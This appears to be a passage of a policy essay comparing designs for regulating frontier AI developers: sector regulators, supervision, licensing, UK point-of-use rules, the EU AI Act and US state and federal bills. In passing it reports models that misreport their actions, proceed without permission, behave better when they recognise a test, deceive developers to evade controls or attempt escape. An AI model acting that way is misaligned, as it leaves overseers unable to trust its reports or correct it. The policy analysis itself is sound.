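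AI developers learn much of what a model can do by training and then testing it, whereas aircraft engineers can calculate fairly well how a wing will behave before anyone builds it. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, after tests in which the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission, according to press reports quoted by the AI commentator Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

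A regulator cannot approve a frontier model from its design. Before the training run, it can judge the containment, the monitoring and the plan for stopping, but it has to judge the model itself at hold points during training. These pauses are easier in AI than in nuclear construction, because a developer can save a half-trained model, test it for a week and then resume training from the same place.

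Tests of AI models are less reliable than tests of aircraft, though, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

A regulator can recall an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers, much as the FAA can ground a fleet because it knows who owns each aircraft. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Institute for Law & AI explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Such an order would not work on a model whose files anyone can download or that a foreign government has stolen. Publishing a model's files should therefore be the strictest hold point, and the licence must require protection against theft from the start of training.

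Aviation law separates major design changes, which need new FAA approval, from minor ones, which a manufacturer can make under an agreed procedure. An AI regulator would need the same distinction, but it would have to consider more than the model itself, because giving a model new permissions can matter as much as training it further.

### Principles, supervision or licences

Supporters of a sector regulator disagree on how it should work. Ritchie and colleagues want a flexible one with three broad requirements. Developers would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society when developing or deploying a model, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to the regulator, to users and to the businesses that build on their models. Companies would choose how to meet these requirements, as they do under the general duty in British safety law, but the regulator would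 have only one industry to understand.

The requirements would apply above a threshold of computing power. In the chapter, Ritchie and colleagues suggest either 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run, or anything within a factor of ten of the largest model so far. They accept that either figure would need adjusting, partly because newer models get better results by doing more computation after training, which a training threshold does not count.

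*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a GovAI post by Wills based on his longer paper, focuses on the regulator's day-to-day work. Wills takes his model from banking supervision, where officials can read a bank's internal documents, question its staff and examine new products before release. Supervisors also have discretion to give informal advice, ask for changes, delay a launch or go further. Wills would have the law forbid training above a threshold of computing power unless the developer submits to supervision.

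Suppose a supervisor learns in a company meeting that engineers now let an unreleased model edit the code that trains its successor. This might be legal under a rulebook written the year before. A supervisor with discretion could still ask for the test results, insist on closer monitoring and warn the company that the next step needs more evidence. Wills mentions monitoring how developers use their own tools as one of the advantages, and it is a large one because outsiders know so little about internal deployment.

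His supervisors would start by collecting reports and spreading good practice between companies. They could later delay releases or, in extreme cases, revoke licences. He says this would build expertise without imposing rigid rules too soon, because many of the most serious risks are still speculative. The incidents of summer 2026 make such a light start harder to defend, at least for agents that can attack other people's networks.

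Fixed permissions matter much more in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. It proposes three licences:

- a training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP, which requires a plan for reducing the risks and for shutting the system down
- a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which requires them to track their hardware and know their customers
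- an application licence for anyone who builds on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the model gains no significant new capability

The middle threshold looks far too low. A data centre running continuously at that speed would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to finish the smallest training run that needs a licence. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips can reach that speed in theory, so the regulator would be licensing many modest data centres that could not train a frontier model in any useful time. Under the application licence, someone has to test a modified model to establish that it has no significant new capability, so approval is hardly automatic.

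ControlAI would also ban some kinds of AI outright, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. The second ban would forbid existing practice, because frontier companies already use models to help build later ones. An AI Security Board could order a shutdown. Wills would leave such questions to a supervisor's judgement. If automated AI research is as dangerous as ControlAI believes, a clear ban is safer than relying on an official whom a company can wear down, but the ban would stop a lot of useful work if the research is less dangerous than that.

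ControlAI and Ritchie also disagree about AISI. ControlAI would turn it into the regulator, which would give the new body experienced testers from the start. Ritchie would keep the two separate, with strict limits on what they share, because companies might stop confiding in AISI if its findings could lead to enforcement. He also points out that the present voluntary arrangement could fail even if AISI stays separate, because a company that learns of a new danger from AISI may become easier to sue for negligence and so has a reason not to ask.

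Separation would probably keep AISI's access, but it has a drawback that Ritchie does not really address. If AISI cannot pass on what it finds, the regulator needs its own testers, and part of the argument for having one body follow a model through its life no longer holds.

### Anthropic's aviation model

Developers have proposed versions of this design too. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models should have to pass technical tests "like airplanes", and that the government should block or reverse the release of those that fail (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). He named the FAA as the example to follow. He also expected powerful AI to resemble nuclear materials in time, and to need much stricter oversight (Goel, *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma*).

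Anthropic (2026) sets out the details in its Advanced AI Framework and acknowledges that it is more confident about some parts than others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the plan an FAA-style testing regime. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the plan would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a safety framework, produce a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days.

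Each developer would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator, and a government agency could block or pull a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* adds that evaluators could say publicly whether they agreed with the company's conclusions, and that fines would rise with global revenue and repeat offences.

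The thresholds exempt small companies, which weakens the suspicion that a large developer is asking for rules to keep out new rivals. The arrangement with evaluators is less reassuring, because developers hire their own and can look for lenient ones. The framework calls for standards and funding arrangements to prevent conflicts of interest, but the agency would also need to be able to reject an evaluator or repeat the tests.

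Amodei's comparison with aircraft in June concerned the release of models, but by 30 November he wanted the law to cover earlier stages too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that his new outline includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, and independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a power to block training as well as deployment when a model's safeguards haven't kept up with its abilities.

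Together, these proposals are fairly close to nuclear licensing, with hold points and resident inspectors. Anthropic itself plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law. Some critics think even the proposed law is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw "superintelligent" AI, answered that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

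### OpenAI's permission system for training

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases is the most detailed account so far of what permission to train might involve. The fullest description of it is *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site. Under the proposal, a team's safety case for a training run has to cover how training will discourage bad behaviour, how the sandbox will contain the model, and how monitors will catch whatever gets through.

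A colleague who did not help draft the case then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to answer it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff discover something that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must be ready to pause every run that depends on the case.

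During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Staff keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions, and auditors get enough access to check the safety case against the facts. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

An ONR inspector would recognise much of this, including the written case, the challenge from someone who did not write it, the consent before work begins and the duty to stop when the assumptions fail. OpenAI had already used something like a hold point in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company was delaying its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it did smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

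But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company has stopped its own work more than once, so the vetoes may well be real, but outsiders cannot tell whether it should have stopped other runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI's reviews before deployment are also internal.

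Zvi welcomes the number of people who could say no, and would give the board and ordinary technical staff that power too. He doubts that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also argues that an attempted escape should count as an incident even if the sandbox holds, much as British industry reports near misses. A regulator could adopt that rule at once.

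OpenAI has been far more cautious about giving the same powers to a government. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the company's proposal for international standards would not automatically create licensing or mandatory review before release. In a later proposal, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies should prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open who would enforce this. A sector regulator is the obvious candidate, and it could begin by requiring OpenAI to provide the proof its leaders proposed.

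### The risks that supporters accept

Ritchie and colleagues worry most about cost. Britain is a small market, and a company may leave if it faces expensive rules there that it does not face elsewhere. The public would then lose the benefits of the technology, while the risk from models abroad would stay about the same. They therefore advise building on the EU's requirements and on promises that companies have already made. They also think most of the economic gain will come from using AI, so rules on a few developers need not cost the wider economy much, which is plausible as long as the developers stay.

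Delay is harder to deal with. ONR and its partner agency took five years, from 2017 to 2022, to assess a single Chinese reactor design, while OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after its predecessor. A regulator that waited for a complete file before starting its review would always be examining obsolete models, which is a good argument for the continuous access that Wills describes. Supporters disagree about whether slowness is a fault. Ritchie and colleagues see it as a drawback to limit, whereas Amodei proposes a waiting period because he wants AI development to slow.

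Wills acknowledges that officials who can decide case by case may decide arbitrarily, that companies may not know how to comply, and that an overzealous supervisor could block useful products. Events in the United States suggest that doing without a regulator does not remove this problem. In June 2026, the administration restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes this as a de facto licensing scheme. A statute could at least require reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal.

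The regulator would have to hire largely from the companies it regulates, and many of its staff would expect to go back. Wills warns that higher salaries in industry could make supervisors too deferential, but hopes that public service and real authority will attract good people anyway. The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out some of its checks, a practice that was heavily criticized after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. An AI regulator short of engineers would also be tempted to use company employees, and would have only a handful of companies to draw them from.

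He also expects a supervisor's files to attract hackers and its remit to expand into matters that other regulators handle better. Both dangers grow with the supervisor's access, which is also what makes supervision useful.

A new regulator would also take work to set up. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, published in June, was much vaguer about measurement methods, thresholds and assessors than about overriding state laws, and that most of what the system needed did not yet exist. ONR inherited an inspectorate that was already more than fifty years old, whereas an AI regulator kept separate from AISI would have to recruit its staff from scratch.

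## The case for existing regulators acting at the point of use

Britain's regulators for medicines, aircraft, banks and broadcasting already have trained staff, legal powers and long experience of the firms they oversee. Supporters of point-of-use regulation doubt that a new agency would handle AI in these fields better.

### One model, many uses

How much harm a model can do depends largely on what people use it for. In evidence to the UK Parliament, a witness who welcomed the British approach contrasted using a language model to write poetry, where a mistake harms nobody, with using one to recommend medical treatment, where a mistake may kill a patient. The witness added that plenty of existing law applies to language models, even though Parliament may not have had them in mind when passing it.

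Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to sort scans by urgency. Whether this is safe depends on how long a patient with a missed tumour would wait, and on whether a radiologist looks at every scan anyway. Health regulators are used to such questions. An AI regulator could learn to ask them, but it would need to hire doctors, and later experts in aviation and banking.

The fault may also lie outside the model. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), the Labour peer Baroness Antrobus described an American strike that March on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed more than 150 people, mostly schoolgirls. Some people blamed AI, but she said the military had failed to update its database of targets, and its system made 1,000 decisions an hour, too many for anyone to check. Testing an AI model on its own would not have revealed either problem. She concluded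 that defence needs its own approach.

Supporters also object to duplication. The technology minister Baroness Lloyd said in the same debate that a single AI regulator in legal services would risk duplicating the work of existing regulators. Her point about legal services applies at least as well to medicine and aviation, where a regulator can already refuse to approve an unsafe product.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, thought it impossible for one AI regulator to cover business, health, education, defence and the media. This is a good argument against having one regulator for all uses of AI, but a weaker one against the body Ritchie and colleagues propose, which would oversee a few developers and leave hospitals to the health regulators.

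### Britain's five principles

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government adopted this approach in a white paper of March 2023. The paper gave existing regulators five principles to interpret within their own remits. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the Commons science and technology committee, lists them as:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
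- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The principles are broad because they have to mean something different in each field. Fairness in a bank's lending is a different problem from fairness in a hospital's waiting list. The government did not at first give regulators a legal duty to follow the principles.

In February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) described a new central team to assess AI risks across the economy, help regulators share knowledge and look for gaps between them. The government planned a register of AI risks and a steering committee of officials and regulators, and asked some regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April.

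It also gave regulators £10 million to build expertise. That is an average of less than £800,000 for each of the 13 or more regulators with some remit over AI, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends.

Some regulators already coordinated through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members are Ofcom (communications), the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office (personal data). In 2024 the forum was setting up a trial advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, for businesses with new products. Such a service can spare a company from asking four regulators the same question. But the forum gives its members no new powers over AI, and none of the four is mainly concerned with physical safety.

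The government admitted that highly capable general-purpose models were a challenge for a system that regulates AI according to the context in which it is used. It therefore made a case for binding duties on the few companies that develop these models, while existing regulators continued to oversee their use, but it was in no hurry to legislate.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes the conditions the UK government set for considering new AI legislation. Existing safeguards would have to be inadequate, and ministers would have to have identified a targeted remedy. Ministers would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.

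Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the British approach at the time, according to the government. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, a legal commentary from September 2026, reports that OpenAI now wants AI-specific rules to replace the sector-by-sector system, with a central role for AISI.

### What ministers have said since

Labour came to power in July 2024 and promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. Twenty months later, Computer Weekly's opinion article *The upcoming King's Speech* complained that there was still no bill or consultation. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either.

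In the June debate, Lord Harper asked why the government had dropped its commitment. Baroness Lloyd answered that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" because AI is a general-purpose technology and regulators understand the risks and markets in their own sectors. Her Conservative predecessors had thought this approach compatible with duties on developers, and she did not explain why it ruled them out.

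The government had written to 19 regulators in January, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. It was also preparing a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products under adapted rules, in what officials call sandboxes. Lloyd pointed out that existing laws assume a human in every vehicle and a crew on every ship. A transport regulator is well placed to know which of those rules still matter for safety. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, feared that a successful trial could lead ministers to set aside the law permanently.

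Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office and created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

Kanishka Narayan, previously the junior minister for AI, is still responsible for AI and now attends Cabinet. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to him from the chair of the Commons science committee, lists him as Minister for Artificial Intelligence in both the Cabinet Office and the renamed business department.

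It is less clear how much of AI policy he controls. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes responsibilities spread across the centre of government, the business department and the culture department, which now oversees Ofcom. This division matters more than an ordinary reshuffle would, because a point-of-use system depends on someone at the centre noticing what the separate regulators miss.

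Burnham sounds more worried than his predecessor. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he told MPs on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he was relieved he had been persuaded to have an AI minister in Cabinet. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) adds that he had acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough.

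In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by 10 Downing Street, the Prime Minister announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a push for international agreement through the G20. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. He did not announce an AI bill, so for now Britain still relies on its existing regulators.

### The American version

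The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) made a similar case in the United States, proposing to govern AI "by sector and outcomes". Regulators would identify the uses of AI with large consequences, good or bad, and concentrate on those. For example, they might focus on a system that decides who gets a loan rather than one that answers questions about a bank's opening hours.

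Existing agencies would do most of this work, but the memo also called for some new central authority to keep their rules consistent. It could be a standalone agency, an office in an existing body such as the Department of Commerce, or a unit close to the president that advised other agencies without regulating anyone itself. On a standalone agency, its arguments were:

| Issue | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
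| Expertise | Keeps knowledge of AI in one place | Draws decisions away from agencies that know each field |
| Attention | AI is not lost among an older agency's other duties | Two agencies may review the same product, or the second may simply approve what the first decided |
| Reach | Can see across overlapping jurisdictions | Executive and independent agencies cannot give each other orders |
| Cost | None claimed | Costs most to set up and takes longest |

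The memo raised the same objections about rubber-stamping and limited authority to an office inside an existing department. They are objections to adding a second layer of review, wherever it is located.

The White House still favours something like this approach. In its National Policy Framework for AI, it suggests relying on existing agencies and industry standards, according to The Straits Times' *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*. But when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls on the models themselves, which are hard to describe as regulation at the point of use.

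### Uses that no regulator covers

The main objection is that many uses of AI have no regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, looked for such gaps in July 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, it found that nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment. Education and policing had an uneven network of regulators, and no regulator directly oversaw much of what central government departments did.

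Ministers often reply that some laws apply in every sector, and Lloyd mentioned data protection law in June. The institute had already commissioned a legal analysis from AWO, a data rights agency, which found that in these areas data protection law and the Equality Act often failed to protect people or give them an effective route to redress.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, the Conservative who opened the June debate, gave the example of young people who do not know that AI has rejected their job applications. They have little chance of redress even if they find out. He asked Lloyd what happens in a field with no competent regulator. She replied that consistency is not always the most important principle and that each regulator can apply its own duties to AI. That approach does not help where there is no regulator.

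Supporters can give a better answer than hers by pointing out that Parliament can widen an existing body's remit once someone finds a gap. The Commons science committee took roughly this view in 2024. It thought the government was right to work through existing regulators, but wanted ministers ready to legislate quickly if any regulator lacked the powers it needed. It also asked for more money for regulators and a quarterly review of the whole approach.

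One recent example is the Crime and Policing Act, passed in April 2026, which lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with chatbots that produce potentially illegal content. In another, the employment minister, Kate Dearden, opened a consultation in July on how employers use technology to monitor workers and make decisions about them, with new regulation among the options.

These measures show that governments can fill gaps without creating an AI regulator, but that the process is slow. The Act took 14 months to pass Parliament, according to LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing for a world*, and Dearden's consultation began three years after the Ada Lovelace Institute identified employment as a gap. Better coordination would have helped officials notice the problem sooner, but a committee of regulators cannot use a power that none of its members has.

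### Why the design says little about training

Point-of-use regulation suits public deployment, because hospitals, airlines and banks already have regulators who can inspect them and order them to stop. During training there is no patient or passenger yet, and so no obvious regulator. In internal deployment the developer is using its model, but to write software and do research, which have no regulator of their own. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, does not mention frontier developers in its plans for AI.

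One answer is to add duties for developers and leave everything else unchanged, as the Conservative government suggested in 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly praises the sector approach as adaptable but accepts that frontier AI may need more central control. This is sensible, but it concedes that regulating at the point of use does not cover training, since a body other than the medicines regulator would have to enforce the new duties.

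Narayan gave MPs a different answer on 8 July, shortly before his promotion. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he said that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to test closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He attributed this access to Britain having built an institute that companies wanted to work with, and said he knew of no country outside the United States that had such access because a statute required it. He did not rule out a statute, but wanted evidence that it would improve on an arrangement that worked.

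That was a reasonable position in July, but by September Anthropic had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, a first for a major model according to Mondaq. Under the conditions ministers set in 2024, this is a reason to legislate, because it shows that voluntary measures do not bind every company. Testing a model shortly before release is also too late to prevent an accident during training.

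AISI's position also depends on ministers. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned in June that a future government could repurpose or close it overnight, and proposed making it an independent statutory body. Seven weeks later the government moved it to another department to strengthen AI policy. The move showed how easily ministers can change the institute's place in government.

Narayan also argued that Britain has little power over training. He said that none of the three companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. When an MP suggested that Britain could not stop the release of a dangerous model, he agreed and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either, many of which anyone can download. He therefore wanted the country to become more resilient instead of relying on containment.

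Existing regulators could do a lot of this work, for instance by requiring hospitals and power companies to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. Such requirements would be worth having even if Britain had a very strict licensing system. But regulating only the use of AI leaves the risk at its source to the countries where companies train their models. The United States is one of those countries, so an American minister could not give Narayan's answer.

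## What current laws and bills would set up

American lawmakers have written far more about developers' duties than British lawmakers have. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but by early December 2026 it had three serious proposals before it, and several states had their own laws. The EU has had binding rules for general-purpose models since 2025. Most of these laws and proposals use some form of sector regulator, though the regulator's powers differ a lot between them.

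### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As Tam explains in *United States*, a law-firm guide for AI companies, the act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those that also earn over $500 million a year. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes.

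The Act gives the office no power to inspect an AI company or hold back a model, although the range of hazards it watches makes it a little like a cross-industry safety body. The Act does require a large developer to send the office summaries of its own assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the stricter rules.

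New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It follows California's law fairly closely but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also places a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

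*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows how the definition of an incident affects what must be reported. The California and New York laws mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, so a model could escape without causing a reportable incident. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A federal draft of June 2026 did not require harm but left out deception. A regulator that wants early warnings needs a definition that includes deception and does not require harm.

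*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The state laws require this. Officials can learn from a framework what the company intends to do, but no state official in California or New York has to test the model.

### Europe's division of labour

The EU's AI Act combines two of the designs. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise uses of AI. The national authority for a bank's credit-scoring system is normally the financial regulator, and the authority for a medical device is the body that already checks medical devices. If a national authority cannot get the information it needs about an underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

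The EU AI Act's strictest duties on models start at 10^25 operations used in training, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

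These powers are strong, but the Act is product law and does much less before release. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, so the Commission may learn of a training run before it ends.

The Act is unclear about models used inside a company. Its preamble exempts a model used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If an unreleased model writes code for a public chatbot, the company could probably argue that the exemption applies, and the Commission could dispute this.

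### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American proposals that would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act in early December. Senator Adam Schiff sponsors the MONITOR Act. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

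MONITOR is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The requirement works like a type certificate in aviation, but the bill includes little of the nuclear licensing system. If only release needs approval, a company could use a model internally for months before the government had to decide whether to approve it.

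FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases, the largest developers would publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Without federal standards, auditors would presumably spend much of their time checking whether companies follow the frameworks they wrote themselves.

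SAFE would give the government the most control. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal deployment and before release, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

SAFE would also let CAISI, the federal body that tests models, make a company set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. ControlAI wants such a ban written into law, while SAFE would leave the decision to officials.

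The draft would turn CAISI from a tester into a regulator. Ritchie opposes making the same change to AISI in Britain because companies might stop confiding in it. His objection is weaker here because SAFE's evaluators would not need a company's permission to enter its building, but they would still learn more from engineers who were willing to talk to them.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a cyber-capable AI agent damaged a network, the owner could seek compensation without waiting for Commerce to act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

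None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In July, FRONTIER would still have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's summary of 19 November replaced the ban with a federal minimum that states may exceed. She had not published the full text by 29 November.

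The bill's drafters had lost support because of the earlier approach. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called FRONTIER's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The trade group CCIA still wants a single national rulebook. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on the group's own assumptions, so the estimate is weak evidence.

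### Whether a judge should decide

Anthropic's draft bill also relies on the Commerce Department, but the department would have to ask a judge to halt a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no other federal department or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Commerce would then have to prepare an application and persuade a federal judge in Washington. Although quick for a court case, this process would be a slow way to respond to a cyberattack.

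The judge would also have little experience to go on. As Baker Botts notes, no disclosed incident has done harm on the scale the draft requires. Commerce would be arguing about what a model might do, probably against a company that knew the model much better.

Involving a judge could protect a company from an official with political motives, and Anthropic has recent reasons to want that. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. SAFE's sponsors also promise "due process".

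Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. The draft would override certain state laws, although Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there is a strong federal law. The draft is a rather weak law to exchange for that authority. Amodei's later outline covers training and internal use more fully, so the draft may not be the company's final position.

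### Other departments, and a duty of care

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would instead give the job to the Department of Homeland Security, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

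Homeland Security deals with threats to many industries, so this bill comes about as close as any of the federal bills to setting up a cross-industry body. It covers a system only if the system cost more than $100 million in computing to train, a company offers it to others, and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model might therefore be exempt during the months when people know least about it.

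The bill also does not cover incidents that happen during structured testing. On a plain reading, it would not have covered the breach at Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed that breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The tests, some of them classified, would look for loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", among other dangers. The department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has long experience of keeping secrets.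 Developers would have to take part in the tests before deploying a model, which is a weaker requirement than passing them.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan, which is still a framework and not a bill, would create a new agency called the National AI Charter Authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). AI companies would need a charter, modelled on those of national banks and renewed every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Each company's board would include a union representative, whereas the Robens committee wanted trade unionists on the regulator's board, where they would have had some say over every company.

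Jayapal would have Congress itself approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, which would include every leading developer. Congress would then make the most technical decisions in the system, although it has fewer technical staff than the other bodies involved.

A Senate draft from September comes closest to Britain's general duty, the main tool of the 1974 Act, but covers only one industry. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI firms and give the government power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

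### The White House Accord

In the meantime, the federal government relies mainly on promises. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI, signed an accord on AI with President Trump in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

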